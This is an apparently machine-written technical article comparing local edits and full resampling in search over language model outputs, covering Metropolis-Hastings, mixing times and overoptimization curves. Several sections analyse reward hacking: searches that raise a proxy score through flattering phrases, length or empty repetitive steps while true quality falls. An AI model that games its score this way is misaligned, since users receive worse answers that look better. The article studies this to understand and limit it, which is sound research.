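# Local edits and full resampling in search over language model outputs

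## What a search over model outputs consists of

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Its answer to a question is one of very many it could have given, and often a better one exists. Search over model outputs is a family of methods that use extra computation to look for a better answer without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. The search produces candidate answers, scores each one, and uses the scores to decide what to return. The model whose outputs it searches is called the base model.

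These methods differ most visibly in how they produce the next candidate. Some discard the old answer and start again, while others keep part of it. This choice affects which answers a search can find within its budget, and may affect how easily the search exploits mistakes in its score.

### Writing from left to right

Language models write in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. For a prompt x and an output made of tokens y₁ to y_N, the probability of the output is a product:

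p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

The model computes a distribution over the next token from all the tokens before it, a sampler draws one token from that distribution, and the process repeats. The sampler therefore draws each token without any information about later tokens, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*.

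Redrawing the ending of an answer takes little computation. If a search keeps the first forty tokens and deletes the rest, the model has the same input it had when it first generated the next token, so the new ending is an ordinary draw from the model. Software can also store the intermediate results for the forty kept tokens and reuse them across many continuations.

When a search fills a gap in the middle of a text, the text a before the gap and the text b after it both stay fixed. The probability of a fill m is then proportional to p(m | a) · p(b | a, m), so the fill has to follow from a and lead into b. A left-to-right model can compute both factors for any given fill, but it can only sample from the first, and most such samples will clash with b. Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen (2023) note in *Meet in the Middle* that finding the most probable fill of M tokens takes time exponential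 in M. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a gap of three tokens has about 10¹⁴ possible fills. In practice M is also unknown, so a method has to choose how many tokens go in the gap as well as which ones. *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (2020) includes this requirement in its definition of the task.

Redrawing a middle is hard for a plain left-to-right model, but extra training can make it somewhat easier. In fill-in-the-middle training, developers rearrange documents so that the middle comes last, and the model learns to write it after reading both sides. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) found that rearranging half the training data this way did not worsen ordinary left-to-right prediction. Nguyen and colleagues object that such a model still gives more weight to the last few tokens of its input, which makes it hard to balance the two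 sides.

### The four parts

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, divide a search into a proposer, which supplies candidates, and a verifier, which scores them. Comparing local edits with full resampling requires a slightly finer division into four parts. The move, called a "proposal" in the sampling literature, is the rule for producing a new candidate, either from the current output or from scratch. The proxy score is the number the search tries to raise. It may come from a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), a language model acting as judge, a test suite, or the base model's own probabilities. The keeping rule determines whether a new candidate replaces the old one, is kept alongside it or is discarded. A final rule picks the answer to return from the candidates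 kept.

The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n independent outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Majority voting draws outputs the same way but ignores the score and returns the most frequent final answer. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the outputs that give each final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The rule for choosing the final answer can change the result even when the candidates and their scores stay the same. Suppose a model writes six solutions to a problem asking for the average speed of a car that covers 180 km at 60 km/h and then 120 km at 40 km/h. Three solutions give 43 km/h and score 0.2 each, two give 50 and score 0.5 and 0.4, and one gives 45 and scores 0.8. Majority voting returns 43. Weighted voting returns 50, the correct answer, because its scores add up to 0.9, compared with 0.8 for 45 and 0.6 for 43.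 Best-of-n returns 45 because that solution has the highest single score.

Published methods often change several parts at once, which makes it hard to credit an improvement to any one of them. For example, *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) introduces QAlign, which redraws the endings of answers instead of drawing whole answers as best-of-n does. QAlign keeps or rejects each candidate by Metropolis-Hastings, a sampling rule that sometimes accepts a lower-scoring candidate. It then takes a vote over the outputs it has visited (or, for open-ended text, picks the one most similar to the others), whereas best-of-n picks the top-scoring output. If QAlign beats best-of-n, the move may have contributed little. Weighted majority voting is a more informative comparison because, with enough computation, it and QAlign approach the same decision, leaving the move and the keeping rule as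 the differences. One experiment by Snell and colleagues comes closer still to isolating the move. The same model writes N answers either independently or as a chain of revisions, and the same selection rule picks from both sets.

A fair comparison also has to hold the budget fixed, and the budget can be measured in several ways. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) counts calls to the base model for samples plus calls for scores and probabilities. Other papers count tokens. The two measures can give different results because some moves generate very little text but require a lot of scoring.

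### Four moves on one wrong solution

Suppose the current solution to the car problem has ten lines of twenty tokens each. The first two lines set out the method and correctly give 3 hours for the first stretch. The third line divides 120 by 40 and gets 4 hours instead of 3. The remaining lines use the 4, which leads to a total of 7 hours and an answer of about 43 km/h.

| Move | Kept | Redrawn | Model's input while redrawing | Tokens written |
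|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regeneration | Nothing | All ten lines | The prompt | 200 |
| Suffix resampling, cut before line 3 | Lines 1–2 | Lines 3–10 | The prompt and lines 1–2 | 160 |
| Token edit on the "4" in line 3 | Everything else | One token | The text before the gap; the text after it enters through scoring or special training | 1, plus scoring |
| Self-refinement | Nothing by rule, though the model may copy | All ten lines | The prompt, the old solution and usually feedback | 400 with written feedback |

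Full regeneration draws a complete new output from the prompt, independent of earlier ones. The model has to generate the two good lines again and may not reproduce them. However, the new solution does not build on the old mistake and may take a different approach.

Suffix resampling keeps the output up to a cut point and lets the model write the rest again. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for machine translation, introduced the version that QAlign uses, where the cut is picked uniformly at random. On the car problem, a random cut means generating about 100 tokens on average, half as many as a fresh solution. But only a cut at or before the wrong token can remove the error. If that token is at the end of line 3, about three cuts in ten are early enough, and even then the model may write the same 4 again. The other seven keep the mistake and regenerate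 only text that comes after it.

A token edit changes, inserts or deletes a few tokens and keeps the text on both sides. Only one digit is wrong here, but changing the 4 to a 3 leaves line 4 adding 3 and 4 to get 7, and the final answer stays at 43. A method that takes the later lines into account may also change the 3 back to a 4, because those lines use the 4. The repair therefore needs a series of edits, and the text will contradict itself through most of them. Each edit can also take substantial computation. In the one-token samplers that preceded *QUEST*, the program picks a position, lists the k most probable tokens given the text before it, and scores the whole text with each of them in place before drawing one. If the base model's own probabilities supply the score, then with k at 50 and some 140 tokens after the edit, the model has to process about 7,000 tokens to change one. It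 can process them in parallel, which is much faster than generating them.

Self-refinement shows a model its earlier output, usually with feedback, and asks for a revised version. It is the only one of the four moves that shows the model the wrong line as something to correct. If the model or the feedback locates the error, the model can fix line 3 and carry the change through to line 10 in a single revision. Welleck and colleagues calculate that three rounds, with the model writing its own feedback, generate seven times as many tokens as one answer, or 1,400 here including the first draft. Best-of-8 generates 1,600. The 1,400 excludes the input, which grows because the model has to read its old answer. Feedback from a calculator or a compiler adds information that the model did not have, whereas a model's opinion of its own work may not.

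Self-refinement also does nothing to preserve what was already correct. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise mathematical answers, and with a naive procedure it turned around 38 percent of correct answers into incorrect ones. They attribute this to the training examples, which gave the model only incorrect answers to revise. Their remedy was to add a selection step after the revisions, choosing among all the versions in the chain by vote or by score instead of automatically taking the last one.

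### Proxy score and true quality

Every search raises its proxy score, more or less by construction. The score is supposed to measure true quality, which is what the user wants and which researchers estimate separately with human ratings, known correct answers or independent tests. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises because of errors in the score while true quality stalls or falls.

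A familiar example, from Lambert's course slides on training with human feedback, is long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Snell and colleagues found odder examples when searching over mathematical solutions. They used beam search, which extends several partial solutions step by step and drops the low-scoring ones, with a model that scores individual steps. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others had only one or two steps.

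Best-of-n can have the same problem, even though it involves no climbing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. When scores are imperfect, the top-scoring of n outputs is likely to be good but also likely to be overrated, and the overrating grows with n. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

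### Distance from the base model

To compare weak and strong searches, researchers often measure how far the returned outputs have moved from what the base model would write by itself, usually with KL divergence. This is the average, over the outputs the search returns, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the search and its probability under the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

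Suppose the base model answers the car question correctly a quarter of the time, and a search raises that to three quarters without changing anything else about the answers. Then the divergence is

0.75 · ln(0.75 / 0.25) + 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 0.55 nats.

If the search always returned a correct answer, the figure would be ln 4, or about 1.39. More generally, suppose the base model writes a certain kind of output with probability p. A search that returns only outputs of that kind, and keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model, is ln(1/p) nats from the base model. Ten nats corresponds to a kind of output that the base model writes about once in 22,000 draws.

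### The overoptimization curve

People had often seen scores diverge from quality, but no one had measured the divergence carefully, mainly because human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model and treated as the measure of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the outputs it selected.

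The gold score rose at first and later declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the base model's average set to zero, a simple formula fits:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the search returns outputs with lower gold scores than a single unsearched draw. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). It held, which is better evidence than a fit made after seeing all the data. Larger proxies gave a smaller β, and more training data gave better gold scores.

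Gao and colleagues expect most of the curve's decline to come from outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as very long answers scored by a model that has only learned that longer tends to be better. They show that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not turn the curve down, because it reduces the gain from selection but never reverses it.

The gold model is itself a reward model and may share errors with its proxies that a human rater would not make, so the curve for human judgment could look different. The experiment also covers only best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model in KL divergence for similar gains, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Presumably this also applies to search moves, so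 a chain of small edits and a best-of-n search at the same distance from the base model need not have optimized the score to the same degree.

### Reach and its price

The reach of a search is the set of outputs it has a realistic chance of finding within its budget. Snell and colleagues expect independent samples to cover quite different approaches to a problem, and revisions to make more local changes to answers that are already roughly on track. But independent samples may also miss good outputs. Faria and colleagues cite work on translation by Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, who built high-quality translations by combining pieces of several candidates and found that many of these translations were unlikely to turn up even in a very large pool of samples. A search that keeps good pieces of earlier outputs might find them.

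A reward model has had the least training on text that the base model would almost never write by itself, so its scores are least reliable there. This raises two questions about each of the four moves: which outputs can it reach with a given amount of compute, and does it make reward hacking easier or harder than independent draws would?

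## Theory: which outputs each move can reach

Best-of-n has no fixed target distribution, because it moves further from the base model as it draws more outputs. Most of the theory instead concerns how long a given move takes to reach a target distribution over outputs that is chosen in advance.

### The acceptance rule

Faria and Smith use the target

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the output y, r(y) is its proxy score, and β is a positive number that sets how much the score matters. With β at 1, an extra point of score multiplies an output's probability by about 2.7. A large β leaves the target close to the base model, and a small one concentrates it on the top-scoring outputs. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Turning the right-hand side into actual probabilities would mean dividing by its sum over every possible text, which is far too long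 to compute.

Metropolis-Hastings avoids the sum by comparing only two outputs at a time. One step goes like this:

1. Starting from the current output y, use the move to propose a new output y′. Write q(y′ | y) for the probability that the move proposes y′ from y.
2. Compute the acceptance probability A = min(1, [π(y′) · q(y | y′)] / [π(y) · q(y′ | y)]).
3. With probability A, make y′ the current output. Otherwise stay at y and count it again.

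The unknown sum divides both π(y′) and π(y), so it cancels. The q terms correct for moves that are proposed more often in one direction than the other. Suppose the target gives texts A and B equal probability, but the move proposes B from A nine times in ten and A from B one time in ten. Without the correction, the chain of outputs would spend 90 percent of its time at B. With it, the chain accepts the step from A to B one time in nine. The chance of switching is then one in ten from either text, so the chain divides its time equally. This equality of flows between every pair of outputs is called detailed balance. It guarantees that once the chain's outputs follow the target, they will continue to follow it.

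For suffix resampling from the base model, most of the terms cancel. Let s be the text before the cut, which y and y′ share. The target ratio is

π(y′) / π(y) = exp((r_new − r_old) / β) · p(new ending | s) / p(old ending | s)

To propose y′, the move has to pick this particular cut, with probability 1/length_old, and then write the new ending. To get back, it has to pick the same cut in the new text, with probability 1/length_new, and write the old ending. The proposal ratio is therefore

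q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y) = [p(old ending | s) / p(new ending | s)] · length_old / length_new

Multiplying the two removes every model probability:

A = min(1, exp((r_new − r_old) / β) · length_old / length_new)

If the current output has 100 tokens and scores 2.0, and the proposal has 80 tokens and scores 1.5, then with β = 1 the score term is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and the length term is 100/80 = 1.25. The chain therefore accepts the lower-scoring proposal with probability 0.76. The length term is needed because any given cut has a 1-in-100 chance of being chosen in the current output and a 1-in-80 chance in the proposal, so the reverse move is slightly more likely to pick the same cut.

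The rule uses only scores and lengths, so it works even with a commercial model that returns text without probabilities. Full regeneration is the special case in which the cut always falls at the start, so the length term disappears.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) targets the base model's probability raised to a power, p(y)^α with α above 1, which gives extra weight to outputs that were already likely. It uses no reward model. It also redraws endings from a sharpened version of the model rather than the base model. The probabilities then no longer cancel, but one pass over each text is enough to compute them.

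### The same limit at different speeds

Detailed balance keeps a chain at the target once it is there. To reach the target from any starting point, the chain must also be irreducible, meaning it can eventually get from any output to any other, and aperiodic, meaning it does not cycle through outputs on a fixed schedule. Suffix resampling meets both conditions because, as Faria and colleagues point out, resampling from the beginning can produce any text. A sampler that only replaces tokens is not irreducible over texts of different lengths, because it cannot insert or delete tokens.

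An implementation can easily lose this property by accident. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found that Karan and Du's software rewrites endings only up to the current length of the text, so once an answer gets shorter, it can never get longer again. Their smallest example is a model that writes either "a" or an end marker, with equal probability, for at most two tokens. With α at 2, the target gives a third of its probability to two-token texts, but the share the faulty chain gives them falls to zero as it runs. Letting every redraw continue to the full permitted length fixes the problem.

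All moves that meet these conditions have the same limit. Given unlimited steps, a chain that redraws whole outputs and one that redraws only endings will return the same outputs equally often, so the limit gives no reason to prefer either. They differ in mixing time, which is the number of steps before the chain's distribution is within a chosen distance of the target, whatever output it started from. Karan and Du warn that mixing times can grow exponentially with the length of the text, and real budgets are small. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) ran experiments for *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title. Their sampler builds an answer in blocks, typically of 192 tokens, and takes ten steps after adding each block.

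Slow mixing is usually diagnosed by finding a region that the chain seldom leaves. For a set of outputs that holds at most half of the target's probability, the conductance is the probability that a single step exits the set when the chain starts inside it according to the target. One region with low conductance is enough to make mixing slow. If the outputs are mathematical proofs, one region might be the proofs by induction and another the proofs by contradiction. A chain can edit an induction proof for hundreds of steps without ever reaching a proof by contradiction.

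### Why self-refinement usually lacks the correction

In self-refinement, q(old | new) is the probability that the model would write the old text word for word if shown the new text and asked to improve it. If the model writes a critique first, this probability is a sum over every critique it might have written. Even without a critique, computing it takes another pass through the model and access to token probabilities. *SMCEvolve* (2026) notes, for rewrites of computer programs, that black-box interfaces do not provide these probabilities.

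Researchers who put model-written revisions inside Metropolis-Hastings have mostly dropped or approximated the term. *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (2024) assumes that a revision and its reverse are equally likely, and words its instructions to make this roughly true. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), which revises hypotheses written in ordinary language, accepts or rejects each revision using only the likelihood of the data. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), which revises training tasks, writes out the term and then omits it as intractable.

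Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, had the probabilities because they ran the rewriting model themselves. But their model often returned a sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain. To make the chain accept more real edits, they replaced the probability of going from the new sentence back to the old one with the probability of leaving the old one unchanged. This worked well in practice, but the guarantee no longer held.

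A chain without the correct term can still search well, but its long-run outputs depend on the rewriting model's biases as well as on the target, as in the 90–10 split between texts A and B. If the model tends to lengthen the texts it revises, long texts will accumulate even if the target gives them no extra weight.

The exact correction might not be desirable, because it can reject nearly every repair from a reviser that reliably fixes mistakes and almost never reintroduces them, the same qualities that make the reviser useful as an editor. Suppose the target gives a repaired solution 20 times the probability of the broken one, and the model makes the repair half the time but would undo it only once in a million attempts. The exact rule would then accept the repair about once in 25,000 proposals.

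### Keeping partial success

Suppose an output has two halves, and the base model gets each right one time in ten, independently. Both halves are right in one full draw out of a hundred, so full regeneration needs 100 draws on average. A search that can check each half separately can redraw the first until it is right, keep it, and then do the same for the second. This takes about 20 half-length draws, or a tenth as much text as full regeneration. The gap widens quickly with more parts. With six such parts, full regeneration needs a million draws on average, while the part-by-part search needs about 60 draws, each a sixth of the full length.

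This advantage depends on being able to check partial outputs. If the search can test only complete outputs, it cannot identify which first halves to keep, and nine times in ten it will redraw the second half of a text that is already wrong. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that, for some tasks that ask for a string of D binary digits, any method without a check on partial outputs needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the generator on average, whether it uses local edits or full resampling. At 30 digits, that is more than 500 million calls.

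Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, put the two-halves arithmetic in a general form. They divide an output into H steps, each a token or a longer chunk, and define two coverage coefficients:

C_seq = the maximum of π(y) / p(y) over complete outputs y

C_act = the maximum of π(next step | text so far) / p(next step | text so far) over all steps and all texts so far

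The sequence-level coefficient, C_seq, measures how much rarer an output can be under the base model than under the target. The action-level coefficient, C_act, measures the same thing for a single step. In the example, where each half of the output is one step and the target contains only outputs with both halves right, C_seq is 100 and C_act is 10. Drawing complete outputs until one passes takes time proportional to C_seq, while choosing each step correctly before going on takes time proportional to C_act · H, where H is the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. C_act is never larger than C_seq, but C_seq can reach 2^H while C_act is only 2. In that case, with 30 steps, C_seq is about a billion and C_act · H is 60.

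The step-by-step method needs the true value of every partial output, which is the average weight, exp(r/β) for the target above, that the base model's possible completions would receive. This is usually as hard to compute as the original problem, so people train an approximation, whose small errors can add up. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, overestimating the value of one of three letters by a fraction ε shifts the distribution of finished texts by an amount of order ε√H over H steps, so a 10 percent error seriously distorts the distribution within about a hundred steps. Their algorithm is meant to limit this by sometimes erasing steps it has already taken.

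Suffix resampling with Metropolis-Hastings scores only complete outputs and needs no value function. It can still get some of the gain if the score gives partial credit, such as a point for each correct half, because the chain will then tend to keep a correct first half. It cannot keep a correct second half while fixing the first, because it has to resample everything after the point it changes. Only a token edit or a revision can do that.

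### Keeping an early mistake

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and token 5 determines which of two approaches it follows. The model picks each approach half the time, the current text follows the wrong one, and for simplicity the chain accepts every proposal. How many proposals does it take to switch approaches?

| Where the move cuts | Chance of reopening the decision | Average proposals to switch | Average tokens written | Chance of switching within ten proposals |
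|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token, uniformly | 1 in 20 | 40 | about 2,000 | 22% |
| One of four decision points (tokens 5, 30, 55, 80) | 1 in 4 | 8 | about 470 | 74% |
| Always at the start (full regeneration) | Certain | 2 | 200 | 99.9% |

Uniform cuts generate half as much text per proposal as full regeneration, but they need twenty times as many proposals, so they generate ten times as much text in total. Full regeneration does this well only because a single decision matters. If all four had to be right, a fresh draw would succeed one time in 16.

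Zhou and colleagues proposed cutting at decision points and finding them automatically from the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different tokens. Entropy often stays high for a while after a real choice, so their method cuts more often at positions where it has just risen. To test this, they generated solutions to competition mathematics problems and redrew the ending 16 times from each of several cuts. When they cut at the largest rises in entropy, the number of distinct final answers was 63 percent of the number of redraws, compared with 47 percent at the smallest rises. Rises in entropy are therefore a real but noisy signal, since even the supposedly unimportant positions led to many different answers.

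Their theorem concerns an idealized version called a reasoning tree. Every possible output is a path of T tokens from the root. At most positions only one next token is possible, and the remaining positions are branches, k of them on each path, the earliest at depth b₁. For a fixed accuracy, Zhou and colleagues prove that

- with entropy-based cuts, the mixing time is at most of order e^(2η) · k, where η measures how far the tree departs from perfect symmetry;
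- with uniform cuts, the mixing time is at least of order T/b₁, provided the first branch comes in the first half of the text.

The worked example has k = 4 and T/b₁ = 20. The 8 and the 40 in the table are twice as large because the model picks the old branch again half the time. The lower bound follows from conductance. A uniform cut reopens the first choice with probability b₁/T, so each step leaves the set of paths that share a given first choice with probability at most b₁/T.

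The theorem assumes strong symmetry. The target must give all paths the same probability to within a factor of e^η. The proposal model must not make any continuation much less likely than it would be if all paths were equally likely. Entropy must rise by the same amount at every branch and nowhere else, and the subtrees below each branch must have the same shape. Zhou and colleagues say they chose this setting because a sampler has to explore most when many paths are equally good. They also say the result extends to less regular trees.

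The proof of the upper bound uses only the steps where the sampler cuts at the first branch, which happens with probability 1/k. All paths are identical before that branch, so cutting there amounts to full regeneration. The same argument would give the bound without the factor k for a sampler that always cut at the first branch. The theorem therefore shows that entropy-based cuts can beat uniform cuts, but it gives no reason to prefer either to full regeneration.

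The factor e^(2η) also bounds a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between an output's probability under the target and under the proposal model. This is C_seq with the proposal model in place of the base model. The symmetry conditions keep the factor small, which is exactly when full redraws take little compute. If the factor were 100, as in the example with two halves, the bound would be 100 times as large, and keeping partial success could matter more than escaping early mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that entropy-based cuts scored higher than uniform ones on most benchmarks, but the theorem does not show how much of that comes from restarts and how much from reusing good beginnings.

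### Single-token edits

Forristal and colleagues give a small example of the problem with editing one token at a time. To make "How are you?" sound like Shakespeare, a sampler has to reach "How art thou?", and single-word changes can only get there through "How art you?" or "How are thou?", which are both ungrammatical. If such a sentence is a thousand times less probable than the original under the target, and the move is equally likely in both directions, the chain will accept it about once in a thousand proposals. Even then, the next edit may well change it back. A model trained on modern English will also seldom propose "art" in the first place.

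The car problem needs a series of edits, and the contradictory intermediate texts form a longer barrier of the same kind. Suffix resampling avoids these texts because it writes the correction and its consequences in one proposal.

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied the barrier mathematically. Their sampler picks a random position, hides its token, and redraws it from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks from the text on both sides. A temperature τ controls how random the draw is. They prove that a text of n tokens mixes in order n log n steps, about as fast as one could hope, when τ is high enough that tokens barely influence one another. For BERT, a well-known masked model, the proof guarantees this only for τ above 10, roughly ten times the level at which BERT writes coherent text.

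At low temperatures, the chain can get stuck. Suppose every single-token change that leaves some set of texts replaces a token with one that scores at least Δ lower. The chance of leaving the set in one step is then at most V · e^(−Δ/τ), where V is the vocabulary size. With 30,000 tokens and Δ at 20, the bound is about 6 in 100,000 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 10 trillion at temperature 0.5.

In experiments, Sana and colleagues started pairs of chains from different passages and counted the steps until the two texts were identical. Below a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2, depending on passage length, the texts typically did not become identical within 10,000 steps. One of the traps they found in BERT is a 100-token text made up almost entirely of exclamation marks. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1, further edits tend to add more.

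These chains have no proxy score, and nobody chose the distribution they converge to. Sana and colleagues show that the fill-in probabilities of the five masked models they tested are not consistent with any single distribution over whole texts. A sampler that scores its token edits with a left-to-right model avoids this problem, but it still has to pass through the incoherent texts.

### Drawing new answers in the light of old ones

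Metropolis-Hastings keeps or discards text from the current output. A search can also put earlier answers into the prompt and have the model write a new one from scratch. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) compares such sequential methods with parallel ones, which sample every answer from the original prompt alone.

They model the training data as the work of several sources, each with its own way of answering. For example, one source might contribute 1 percent of the data and find the best answer to some problem once in 1,000 attempts, while the others never find it. Sampling from the prompt alone would then give the best answer once in 100,000 draws, so any parallel method would need about that many. If the model imitated only the good source, it would need about 1,000.

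Yu and colleagues prove that no sequential method is guaranteed to do better than the smaller number, and that this number is strictly smaller whenever the sources differ. Because this doesn't show that any method gets near that minimum, they also analyze a specific one, which adds an answer to the prompt only if it scores above a threshold and starts using these examples once it has collected enough of them. If collecting them takes about 400 draws, the guarantee for this problem is roughly 7,300 draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. For problems that best-of-n would solve within those 400 draws, the guarantee is no better than for best-of-n.

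To prove this result, Yu and colleagues assume that each training document contains a prompt followed by several independent answers from a single source, and that the model has learned the resulting probabilities exactly. Such a model uses earlier answers in its prompt as evidence of which source to imitate. Yu and colleagues also assume that every answer above the threshold is more likely, by a fixed margin, to come from the best source than from any other. The score in the theorem is true quality, so reward hacking cannot occur.

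This account does not model finding and fixing mistakes. The training documents contain no scores or corrections, and a wrong answer in the prompt can only make answers from the same source more likely. The theorem therefore supports showing a model its best earlier answers as examples, but has little bearing on whether a model can refine its own bad answer.

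## Theory: when the move affects reward hacking

If the proxy score were always right, the choice of move would affect only how much computation a search needs. Real scores are sometimes wrong, and a search that is good at raising the score may also be good at finding outputs that it overrates. Whether the choice of move affects this depends mainly on whether the search runs long enough to converge.

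### What convergence settles

Every corrected chain approaches the same target distribution, p(y) · exp(r(y) / β), whichever move it uses. If that distribution puts a lot of probability on hacked outputs, every corrected chain will eventually return them.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets up an artificial model with five possible outputs, few enough to calculate everything exactly:

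| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draw from the base model has an average true quality of 0.31. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, 4 and 5. The target for proxy A averages 0.67 with β at 1/6, but 0.40 with β at 1/20, because those two outputs then take up most of the probability. Full regeneration, suffix resampling and token edits would all eventually reach 0.40, so only a larger β or a better score would raise that average.

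This holds for other corrected samplers too. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) compares a method that copies the more promising of many partial answers, a Metropolis-Hastings chain, and a walk that sometimes deletes text it has generated. With enough computation, all three approach the same target.

The target also preserves the base model's proportions among outputs with the same score. If a tenth of the base model's answers that score 0.95 are hacks, the same is true of the converged chain's answers at that score. Best-of-n also preserves these proportions, because it selects on the score alone. A search that stops early may not, because the answers it returns at a given score also depend on where it started and which changes its move could make.

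Keeping partial progress helps a search assemble a reward hack as much as it helps assemble a correct answer. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point for each of three flattering phrases, and the base model uses each phrase independently in one answer out of a hundred. All three appear together once in a million draws, so best-of-1,000 has about one chance in a thousand of finding such an answer. A search that redraws one sentence at a time and accepts any increase in the score needs about 100 proposals per phrase, or 300 in all, if it works on the phrases in turn.

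Some hacks are harder to reach with local moves. If a judge overrates answers written as dialogues, a search that redraws only the ending of an ordinary essay will not find this hack, while full regeneration might find it in the first few draws. Given unlimited time, any irreducible sampler that keeps its highest-scoring output will find the global maximum, and the move will again make no difference, but practical searches stop far earlier.

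### How far n draws can go

Best-of-n can return an output only if one of its n draws produced it, so it can raise the probability of any output or kind of output by at most a factor of n. If one in a million base-model answers contains a trick, at most 16 in a million best-of-16 answers will contain it.

A similar limit applies to the KL divergence. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score and describe each by its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed. The highest of n draws has density n · u^(n−1), so the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives

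KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The distance grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so best-of-1,000 is only about 5.9 nats from the base model.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), however large n becomes. The formula assumes that the n draws are all different. When no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n at 16 and δ at one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long answers but can be far off for one-word ones.

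### Selecting block by block

A search can also build a 200-token answer in ten blocks of 20 tokens. It draws 16 versions of the first block, keeps the one with the highest score, draws 16 continuations of it, keeps the best, and repeats this until the answer is complete. This generates 3,200 tokens, the same number as best-of-16 on whole answers, but it needs 160 scores instead of 16, and the scorer has to handle unfinished text.

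By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the average divergences of the blocks, each measured given the text already in place. Each block can contribute up to 1.84 nats, so ten blocks can contribute up to 18.4. Plain best-of-n, whose divergence is about ln n − 1, would need roughly 250 million samples to reach that. Selection can make each block up to 16 times as likely, and a complete ten-block answer up to 16¹⁰ times, or about a trillion.

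These are upper bounds, and a search reaches them only if the score distinguishes between candidates at every block. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates comparable bounds of 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with sixteen, for a working system that uses 16-token blocks.

Suffix resampling has a similar limit. Each step chooses between the current answer and one with a redrawn ending. If the cut points do not depend on the text, each step can at most double the factor by which the search has raised any output's probability. If the redrawn endings average half the length of an answer, a first draft and 30 endings contain as much text as 16 full answers. The limit after those 30 steps is a factor of about a billion, compared with 16 for best-of-16.

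Greater distance doesn't by itself mean more hacking. Beirami and colleagues note that block-by-block selection can generally reach similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates, so drawing fewer candidates is one way to limit distance. With two candidates for each of the ten blocks, the upper bound on divergence is 1.93 nats, close to that of best-of-16, but the search generates only an eighth as much text. At an equal number of tokens, though, block-by-block selection is a much stronger search, and it will be better at finding errors in the score if those errors are visible in unfinished text.

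### Why token edits have no such limit

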